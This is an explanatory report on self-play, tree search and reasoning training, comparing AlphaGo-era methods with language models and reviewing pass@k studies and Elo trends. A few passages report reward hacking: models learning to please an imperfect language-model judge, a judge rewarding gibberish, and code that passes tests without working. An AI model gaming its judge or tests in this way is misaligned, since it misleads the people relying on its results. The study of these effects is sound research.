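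DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students with six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved three problems for 21 points, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

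AlphaProof worked under easier conditions than the students did. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) notes that the result took several days of computation, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores from language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the time limit. AlphaProof showed that AlphaGo's method could produce difficult proofs, but it was not the only method that could.

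### The conditions that Go meets

AlphaGo Zero's training relied on four features of Go, and other tasks share some of them.

| Condition | Go | Formal proof in Lean | Programming | Open-ended writing and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules for what each action does | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the code runs on its own | No |
| Cheap simulation | Yes | Yes | Usually | Text is cheap, but learning its effects is not |
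| Unambiguous result | Yes | Yes, for the statement as written in Lean | Only as reliable as the tests | No |
| An opponent that improves with the learner | Yes | No | No | Only if someone can judge who won |

The opponent matters because a program learns little from games that it always wins or always loses. In self-play the two sides stay evenly matched from the first random games to superhuman ones, but a theorem does not get harder as the prover improves. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, all the attempts get the same reward, and training has nothing to reinforce. DeepMind had to build AlphaProof's 80 million statements and its variants of hard problems as substitutes for an opponent.

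When a program is a short routine and the goal is speed, as with AlphaDev, results can be checked almost as reliably as a formal proof. Tests for ordinary software cover only some of the situations in which it will be used, so reinforcement learning can favour code that passes the tests without doing the job. Much professional programming also involves finding out what a customer wants, which no test can determine.

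For open-ended work, the main obstacle is getting a result to learn from. A language model can write a thousand business plans in an afternoon, but it may take years to find out which of them would have made money. Using a second language model as the judge makes results easy to get, but the first model then learns to produce what the judge rates highly, and those ratings may be wrong.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, argued in early 2025 that reasoning training would work best where answers are easy to check. It expected large gains in mathematics and slower progress on jobs such as video editing, where feedback on each decision is hard to get. It thought legal writing and theoretical research might also improve, because people can recognise good work that can't be verified mechanically. Philosophers widely regard Paul Grice's 1975 paper on conversation as strong,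 for example. This is plausible if judges recognise good work more reliably than they produce it. Their judgment is a weaker check than the scoring in Go, though, because a Go program can't win by making a bad position look good to the scorer.

### Tree search in language models

If language models resemble AlphaGo's policy, adding AlphaGo's search to them seems an obvious next step. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this while developing its R1 reasoning model and reported it under "unsuccessful attempts" in its January 2025 paper. Its researchers had the model divide answers into steps and searched over those steps, guided by a value network. They then trained both the model and the value network on the answers the search found, hoping to repeat AlphaGo Zero's cycle of improvement.

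DeepSeek gave two reasons for the failure. The first is the number of possible continuations. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and typically chooses each one from a vocabulary of about 100,000. An answer of 1,000 tokens has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, whereas Dean puts Go's game tree at about 10³⁶⁰. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre answers.

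DeepSeek's other reason was that it could not train a good enough value network, which is probably the more serious problem. A strong policy can discard most continuations, as AlphaGo's did, but the search still needs a way to evaluate the rest. This is harder for a partial solution to a mathematics problem than for an unfinished Go game, where every stone is in view, because the solution may contain a subtle error, or an apparent mistake that the model would correct two lines later.

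DeepSeek found that search with an already trained value network could improve answers, but it failed to keep improving the model by having it learn from its own searches. The company got its main results with a simpler method, reasoning training without search.

Other researchers have had more success where they could check individual steps. In the same month, a team at Microsoft published rStar-Math, which attaches Python code to each step of a solution and discards steps whose code does not run. Four rounds of search and training raised a small model's score on a standard set of competition problems from 58.8% to 90%, with search also guiding the final answers. Lean provides stricter checks, which helps explain why researchers still use tree search in formal proof. However, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that some recent provers replace explicit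 search with the language model's own written reasoning.

Another way around DeepSeek's problem is to search outside language. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained MuZero-like programs on board games and recorded which moves the programs compared and where each move led. They turned these records into written explanations and trained a small language model on them. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although this training included no mathematics. The gains varied between language models, and 36.6 is still a low score. The language model itself never searched, so the experiment did not solve DeepSeek's problem.

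### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero also revived a 2008 debate about general AI, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist, disagreed about whether a single AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a better basic design might be enough. Hanson thought that ability depends mostly on a large store of knowledge and specialised tools, which many organisations build up gradually.

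In October 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side. People had spent centuries developing Go knowledge and teaching it to their children. DeepMind discarded all of it, simplified the program, and still got a stronger player. If accumulated knowledge were the main barrier to rapid progress, he argued, discarding it should have weakened the program. He accepted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but pointed out that humans had needed centuries to learn it under the same rules.

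Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit statistical trends far better than any human, yet nobody thinks sorting brought general AI close. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition but doubted it was the last tool needed, or nearly the last. On this view, the simplicity of one more powerful tool is weak evidence about how many others general AI requires.

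The main question is whether Go is representative of the tasks a general AI would have to perform. AlphaZero supported Yudkowsky's view two months later by mastering chess and shogi with almost no changes, and without the chess knowledge programmers had collected over decades. The work outside games fits Hanson's view better. YouTube's encoder needed a new kind of reward, AlphaProof needed millions of translated problems, and predicting protein structure required a different method altogether.

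Language models partly match what both Yudkowsky and Hanson expected. One fairly simple design handles an enormous variety of tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's argument, but it is first trained on a vast amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge Hanson emphasised. AlphaGo Zero was good evidence that a program can do without human knowledge when it can generate unlimited, perfectly scored experience, but much weaker evidence about tasks where it can't generate such experience.

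### Weaknesses of superhuman Go programs

Even in Go, self-play left blind spots. After AlphaGo responded badly to Lee Sedol's move 78, DeepMind built a set of positions to test for them. Ioannis Antonoglou, who helped build AlphaGo, says in Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* that larger networks, more data and the move to AlphaZero's training eliminated these blind spots, but later research suggests that some remained.

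In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which uses a refined version of AlphaZero's self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it played ordinary Go so poorly that human amateurs could beat it. It won by steering KataGo into unusual positions where KataGo wrongly evaluated a large group of its own stones as safe. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs. In a 2024 follow-up, the researchers tried three kinds of defence, and newly trained opponents defeated all of them.

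A program that trains by self-play only meets opponents that play much as it does. If none of them tries a strategy it is weak against, its games won't reveal that weakness. Training against an opponent that improves with it can therefore make the program very strong on average without correcting serious errors.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a series against KataGo in July 2026, starting each game with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention this main condition. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) report that he lost the opening game and won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

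The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game plus 30-second periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game he followed a known opening sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He did not rely on a trick like the one from 2022.

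Three games are too few to establish how strong KataGo is with this handicap. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two of three about one time in five. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. He said he had chosen that handicap because humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

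## Experiments on reasoning training: new abilities or more reliable old ones

Self-play took Go programs far beyond the humans they had learned from, and researchers disagree about whether reasoning training does the same for language models. A model that solves more problems after training may have learned something new, or it may only have become more reliable at what it could already do sometimes. Since 2025, several groups have compared models before and after training to find out which. Most have found that ordinary reasoning training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, although some modified forms seem to produce new ones.

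### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a convenient example because DeepSeek published the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and trained the base model further using only reinforcement learning. Developers usually train a model to imitate worked solutions first. DeepSeek skipped that stage because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. AlphaGo Zero also learned without human examples, but R1-Zero did so only in part, since its base model had learned from human text.

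Each training step used 32 questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A verifier checked the final answers and rewarded the ones that passed. It also gave a reward for keeping the reasoning and the final answer in separate, marked parts. Training then compared each answer with the other 15 to the same question:

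advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in the others. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. DeepSeek also limited how much the model could change in one step and how far it could drift from a reference copy, which it replaced every 400 steps.

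AlphaGo's policy learned from self-play in much the same way, but R1-Zero had no tree search and no value network.

DeepSeek measured the model's progress on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On the 2024 problems, the model's average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score was 86.7%, well above the average human contestant's. Training lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. The model's answers grew longer during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Its accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, so part of the gain depended on allowing longer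 answers.

At one point in training, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often while reconsidering its work. DeepSeek's researchers called this an "aha moment" and took it as a sign that the model was developing its own ways of reasoning. The change is weak evidence of a new ability, because base models sometimes stop and correct themselves too, and training may only have made this more common.

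### Why training can't reward a solution that never appears

If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, the average reward and every advantage are 0. The question then affects the model only through the reward for layout. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens with exactly the problems the model has most to learn from.

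How much this matters depends on how rare the missing solution is. An approach that would help with any question, and that the base model uses once in 10,000 answers, would appear about 530 times among R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers. Training would reinforce it whenever it led to a right answer, so it would become more common. If the base model used the approach only once in a billion answers, the chance of its appearing at all during the run would be about 0.5%.

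Move 37 had a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, but AlphaGo's search gave untried moves a growing bonus, which reasoning training does not. The model samples answers from its own policy, so it rarely tries approaches that the policy makes unlikely. An approach that helps with only one question is even harder to find. If the model uses it in 1 of every 10,000 answers, it has a 0.16% chance of appearing among 16 answers.

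*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model gives a nonzero probability to every text it is allowed to write, but many correct solutions are so unlikely that no realistic number of attempts would produce them.

Training on easier problems can help a model solve harder ones, because training on one problem also changes what the model does on others. Suppose a solution needs six steps in a row, and the base model takes each step with a probability of 1 in 30. The whole solution then has a probability of about 1 in 730 million. If easier problems teach the model to take each step half the time, that probability rises to 1 in 64, and a group of 16 answers has about a 22% chance of containing the solution. The model can then earn rewards for a solution that it would almost never have found at the start. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026)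 argues that ordinary reasoning training can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. That follows if you consider each problem on its own, but it doesn't rule out this kind of progress from easy problems to hard ones. Only experiments can show how often it happens.

### Counting success over many attempts

Researchers test whether a model can ever solve a problem by letting it try many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over a set of problems, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. In practice, researchers reduce the effect of luck by collecting more than k answers per problem and calculating how often a random k of them would include a correct one.

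Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so its pass@1 is 1%. The chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, so its pass@256 is about 92%. Suppose a trained model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 and pass@256 are both 80%. The base model overtakes it at 161 attempts.

The trained model in this example is far better for almost any practical purpose. Someone who asks the base model 256 times gets two or three right answers on average and needs a way to recognise them. Where a verifier exists, as with proofs in Lean, the base model could be useful because it can solve a wider range of problems given enough attempts. Otherwise, pass@k at large k is mainly useful to researchers for checking whether training has added solutions or only made existing ones more likely.

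### Base models that overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The mathematics tests used versions of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable connections), and trained versions that other groups had released. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for the programming and picture problems, although the starting models in those tests had already been trained to follow instructions.

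The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it during training. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
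| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, but the model could solve slightly fewer of them in 256 attempts. By the end of training, it could also solve about 43 fewer of the 821 new problems in 256 attempts. Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps and most of the loss came later, so some of the loss may come from training for too long on the same 2,000 problems.

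The loss also depended on the training algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared six, and after training, pass@256 on new problems ranged from two points below the base model's to about half a point above it. None of the six clearly increased the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts.

The same pattern appears in individual problems. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its trained counterpart solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed and missed four that the starting model had solved. Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

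Training can make a model lose solutions because its probabilities have to add up to one. Making a favoured approach more likely makes others less likely, and the model may still prefer that approach on problems where it fails. AlphaGo's policy seems to have lost variety in a similar way during self-play.

Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained by distillation, which means imitating the answers of a stronger model, in this case R1. The distilled model beat the base model however many attempts each was given, so the network can learn more than reinforcement learning had taught it. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning fell short because the number of possible texts is vast, and a language model that strays far from its earlier training mostly writes nonsense, which earns no reward.

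### Longer training

NVIDIA researchers replied that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. Using a method called ProRL (2025), they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture that included mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. To keep the model from settling on a narrow range of answers too early, they penalised it for drifting from a reference copy and periodically replaced that copy with the current model. They reported that the trained model solved some problems the starting model never solved, however many attempts they gave it, but pass@k fell on some other tasks.

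Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's researchers, then tested ProRL's models on 3,404 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, most of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

The ratio of losses to gains, almost four to one, makes the training look worse than it was, because the starting model had already solved 2,563 of the questions and had only 841 left to solve. ProRL's model no longer solved about 7% of the first group and newly solved about 6% of the second. Some of the 841 were simple questions of fact, which a model can't answer by reasoning if it never learned the fact.

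The gains in reliability were much larger. On one graph-colouring puzzle, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 12% to 96%, although both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a few other puzzles, ProRL's first version kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested, but on others it fell behind. In a task about counting animals' legs, it led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.

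ProRL started with a model that had been distilled from R1, rather than a base model. The comparison therefore shows what more reinforcement learning adds to a small reasoning model, which may be less than it adds to a model that has had none. Still, a run several times as long as Yue and colleagues' did not reverse their main finding.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A base model given a thousand attempts at an AIME problem can reach the right whole number by luck or through mistakes that cancel out. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a trained version. There were too many solutions for people to read, so a smaller language model judged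 each one several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments on the hardest problems by hand.

The base model caught up as before when only the answers counted, but when the reasoning counted too, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on easier problem sets, and the trained model did not improve on the base model on Minerva, which has many physics questions and whose answers are less uniform than those of the training problems.

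An example in Yue and colleagues' own appendix supports the objection. The appendix presents a base model's solution to a problem about the 900 residents of "Aimeville" as correct. The model twice notices that its work has gone wrong and starts again, the kind of self-correction that DeepSeek admired in R1-Zero. Its final attempt uses a sound method, but it takes a total as 1,924 when the figures add up to 2,024, and subtracts 805 when it should subtract 905. The two errors cancel, so it arrives at the right answer, 73.

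Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky answers by reading the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. They found at least one valid solution for five of six problems from the base model and four of six from the trained one. That sample is tiny, and the Aimeville example suggests the readers were lenient. Their programming results are a better defence, because a program has almost no chance of passing a full set of tests by luck, and the base models overtook the trained ones there too. Faulty reasoning probably inflates base models' scores in mathematics, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

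Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding right answers favours correct reasoning, even though the verifier checks only the final answer. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain correct reasoning, which leads to the right result 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time. Answers with correct reasoning then earn an average reward of 0.9, above the overall average of 0.26, and those with faulty reasoning earn 0.1, so training favours the former. The proof assumes that each group of sampled answers contains both right and wrong ones. It therefore explains how correct reasoning becomes more common, but not how a model could find a solution that it never samples.

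### Karpathy's doubts

In that example, almost a third of the rewarded answers still contain faulty reasoning, and training reinforces those mistakes too. In practice, Wen and colleagues found that late in training their model got nearly all the easier training questions right, but a substantial share of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

Andrej Karpathy made a similar complaint in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, although his definition of Move 37 relies on reinforcement learning. He compared the method to "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may write at length and receive a single score at the end, which training then applies to every step, including the wrong turns. Karpathy thinks people learn to solve intellectual problems differently, by going back over their work and deciding which parts were useful. Training could reward individual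 steps instead, but a language model would probably have to judge them, and the model in training learns to exploit the judge. He recalled a case in which a judge gave full marks to solutions that trailed off into meaningless letters. Even so, he considered reinforcement learning better than earlier methods.

The complaint is mainly about waste. AlphaGo's policy learned from an equally crude signal, but its games took little compute to play. The waste becomes a serious obstacle when a single attempt takes hours, or when a model can make only a few attempts at each task.

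### Choosing among known methods

A more direct way to look for new abilities is to control which methods a model knows before reinforcement learning begins. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) did this in *Select and Improve* with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They invented an arithmetic task with scrambled labels for the numbers 0 to 10, in which sums wrap around at 11 as hours on a clock do at 12. In some problems, the model had to find the result from a starting number and a list of operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number.

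A model could work forwards through the operations or undo them from the end. Either method can solve both kinds of problem, but each is awkward for one kind. The researchers trained some models only on forward solutions, others only on backward solutions, and a third group on a mixture, all for problems of two to five operations. All three groups scored about 80% after this training. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine operations.

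The forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%. The models that had seen both methods reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which method suited which problem. They also carried out each method more accurately, but this mattered less, and in other runs it happened only when the new problems were harder than the earlier ones. None of the single-method models discovered the other method, although it would have earned them many more rewards.

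When the researchers chose training problems so that nine-tenths suited forward reasoning, the share of forward solutions rose to match. A sudden increase in one style of reasoning can happen because training rewards a habit the model already had. This may also explain the sudden increase in R1-Zero's use of "wait".

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. Writing down an intermediate step brings no reward by itself, so training favours the step only if the model, as it already is, would do better after writing it than before. The paper illustrates this with a program in a corridor of ten positions, with a reward at the right-hand end. The program has two internal states, and at first it always walks left in the first and right in the second. After one round of training, it has learned to switch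 to the second state before walking. This thinking step helps because the program already had a good policy in that state. By the tenth round, it walks right from either state without switching.

The arithmetic experiment is unusually clean, but it used one small model and three runs per condition. A large base model is trained on human writing that contains a huge number of methods, so it would be much less restricted if reasoning training could only select among methods the model had already learned.

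### Combining known methods

A proof can be new even if every step is familiar. Training that teaches a model to combine skills could therefore produce original results without adding any new basic skill.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They treated each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and use solution structures absent from training. The models learned balanced structures such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) before deep, lopsided ones. They stayed weak on structures where most of the calculation is on the right, as in 8 − (2 × (3 + 1)), possibly because a model that writes from left to right has to write the 8 before calculating the rest.

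*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining pairs of problems, so that a model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs averaged 69%, compared with 40% for one trained on the separate problems. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 58% to 78%. These gains are large, and the chains were longer than any in training. But the scores are averages over single attempts, and the comparison model already solved many of the chains, so they don't show that models needed the paired training to be able to solve the longer chains.

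Krishnamurthy and colleagues regard such results as improvement of old methods, because a model that makes fewer mistakes per step can complete more steps. The disagreement is partly about the word "new". In the six-step example above, greater reliability at each step makes a practically impossible solution fairly common, and a user could reasonably call that a new ability. Experiments so far have not fully settled the question. As late as September 2026, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) described this effect of reinforcement learning as much less studied than the effects of examples and imitation.

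### Solving problems the base model never solved

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting point comes from *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, by Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues at Apple (2026). To change how a model explores during training, they had it write a short plan in ordinary language before acting. They raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, for the plan only. A random change to an action, such as tapping the same button in a slightly different place, often makes no real difference, while a different plan usually leads to a different result. After the model failed, they sometimes also showed it its earlier plan and had it criticise that plan and write another.

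On a set of programming problems, the starting model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts per problem. The best ordinary training method reached 64% in a single attempt. The model trained with plans reached 73% in a single attempt, so it must have learned to solve some problems, at least 4% of the set, that the starting model had failed 2,048 times. No stronger model helped it. It had trained on these problems, but Szot and colleagues report that it also did better on unseen tasks.

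The four-point margin is small, but it contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning can never pass the starting model's limit. It also fits the sampling argument, because the researchers got it by making the model try things that ordinary sampling would have missed.

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then continued reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reasoning training lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 test problems that the starting models had never solved, 226 became solvable, though the figures imply that about 38 previously solvable problems no longer were.

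These numbers warrant caution. One of the five starting models was a version of Qwen3 that had learned from R1. DeepSeek had reported that it scored about 86% on AIME 2024, but in Cai and colleagues' tests it solved none of those problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. Their set-up probably handicapped the model, perhaps by cutting its answers short, and part of the improvement may come from the model adapting to that. The average for ordinary training also hides large gains and losses. Ordinary training raised one model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% and lowered another's on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 36.7%.

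### From small open models to the largest ones

For small open models, the evidence in 2026 still mostly supports Yue and colleagues' view of ordinary reasoning training. Such training makes a model much more reliable at reaching solutions it rarely found before, adds few that were out of practical reach, and often loses some. There is less support for their stronger suggestion that the base model sets an upper bound. The Apple result exceeded that bound without a teacher, and the work on combining skills shows a plausible way for training on easier problems to do the same.

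The implications for the largest models are much less clear. According to Wen and colleagues, cost kept most studies to models of at most 32 billion parameters, whereas R1-Zero's base model has 671 billion. Yue and colleagues' own training run generated about 460,000 answers of up to 8,192 tokens each, while R1-Zero's generated more than ten times as many, with a length limit up to eight times as high. Model size can also change the outcome. DeepSeek found that its R1-Zero method worked poorly on a 32-billion-parameter model, which improved more by imitating R1.

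A larger base model should benefit more from training because it has more methods to choose from and combine, but it should also solve more problems before training, which leaves fewer to gain. In Wu and colleagues' tests, two 14-billion-parameter models lost 23 questions each and gained 8 and 16, a much smaller net loss than ProRL's. But their developers had also trained them differently, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of size.

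Outsiders can't run the same test on the leading commercial models, because it requires sampling the base model hundreds of times per problem and companies seldom release the base model. They also seldom describe the training in detail. It may well include guided exploration, worked solutions from other models, or problems arranged from easy to hard, which are the changes that helped in the small experiments. The mathematical proofs that companies announced in 2026 are evidence of what their finished models can do, but not of which stage of training was responsible.

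A base model that saw a test problem in its training text may recall the solution after enough attempts, which adds to the uncertainty. A company could avoid this by giving its base model and its reasoning-trained model the same newly written problems, allowing each a thousand attempts, and checking the reasoning as well as the answers.

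## Performance records: whether AlphaGo and reasoning models broke the trend

Outsiders can't experiment on the largest reasoning models, but they can track the best test scores over time. If a method is a real advance, scores should jump or start rising faster once developers adopt it. AlphaGo put computer Go roughly four to eight years ahead of its earlier trend. General AI progress has also sped up since 2024, putting the best models a year or two ahead of the earlier trend, but reasoning training is only one of several possible causes.

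### Counting a jump in years

Whether a new record counts as a jump depends on how far ahead of the earlier trend it is. The research group AI Impacts, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), measures this by calculating how many years the old rate of progress would have taken to produce the new result. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units and progress had been running at two units a year. At that rate, a new record of 800 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years and calls those of 100 years or more large.

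The group examined 38 trends and found at least one such jump in 20 of them. This share is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years of progress at once in the energy released per weight of explosive. Chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition didn't have one in 2012 either, when the neural network AlexNet won the field's main contest and persuaded most researchers to switch to neural networks. So a method can transform a field without a jump of this size, although the AlexNet comparison uses only two years of earlier results.

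The answer also depends on the curve one fits. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing by a constant percentage each year, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had already been accelerating. Even the fairly regular chess record leaves room for judgement. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes a chess jump of just over five years in 2007, while AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports one of four years in 2008.

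Go is not among the 21 areas in the investigation, but DeepMind published enough ratings for anyone to do the calculation.

### Elo ratings

A gap in Elo ratings translates into a chance of winning by this formula:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated 250 points above the single-machine version. Since 10 to the power of −250/400 is about 0.24, the formula gives the stronger version a 1 ÷ 1.24, or 81%, chance of winning. It actually won 77% of their games. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with the constant *e* instead of 10, but their statement that 230 points means a 79% chance is correct only with 10.)

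Elo ratings make trends easy to fit because a given gap in rating means the same odds of winning at every level of play. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, points out that the rating of the best chess programs rose almost linearly for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. Each doubling of computing power therefore came with a roughly constant gain in points.

### How far AlphaGo was ahead

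The best programs in DeepMind's 2015 tournament, apart from AlphaGo, were Crazy Stone and Zen. Both were ranked 6 dan on the KGS server, where one amateur rank is worth roughly 230 Elo points. Zen had already reached 5 dan in 2011, so the record rose by only about one rank in four years. This was slower than the rate the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he wrote that Go programs had recently been improving by about one dan a year.

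The table measures AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone, which had a rating of 1,929, at both rates.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating | Points above Crazy Stone | Years of progress at one dan a year | Years of progress at one dan in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, one GPU | 2,181 | 252 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| One machine, two GPUs | 2,738 | 809 | 3.5 | 14 |
| One machine, eight GPUs | 2,890 | 961 | 4.2 | 17 |
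| Many machines (beat Fan Hui) | 3,140 | 1,211 | 5.3 | 21 |
| Seoul version (beat Lee Sedol) | 3,739 | 1,810 | 7.9 | 31 |

Calculating the size of the jump requires subtracting the time since the previous record, which is less than a year for the Fan Hui version. If progress is assumed to be one dan a year, no version of AlphaGo reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but at the slower rate, every version does except the one with a single GPU.

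Handicap games are a useful check on the ratings. The eight-GPU version of AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it the equivalent of three free moves. Each free move is worth about one rank, and a 77% win rate adds almost one more rank, so AlphaGo was about four ranks ahead. This matches the 4.2 years in the table.

The rate of improvement depends on the start date chosen. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs had passed the level of human beginners by 1987. Beginners start at 30 kyu, which is 35 ranks below 6 dan, so from 1987 to 2015 the average gain was at most about 1.25 ranks a year. That is close to Bostrom's figure, although a rank may not be worth the same number of Elo points at every level.

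Other start dates make AlphaGo look less exceptional. Miles Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published the day before the Lee match, cites an extrapolation from 2011 that put superhuman play in 2015, so AlphaGo was not early on that trend. He also describes rapid progress by other programs just before DeepMind announced its result. Facebook's Go program gained two or three ranks within a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016.

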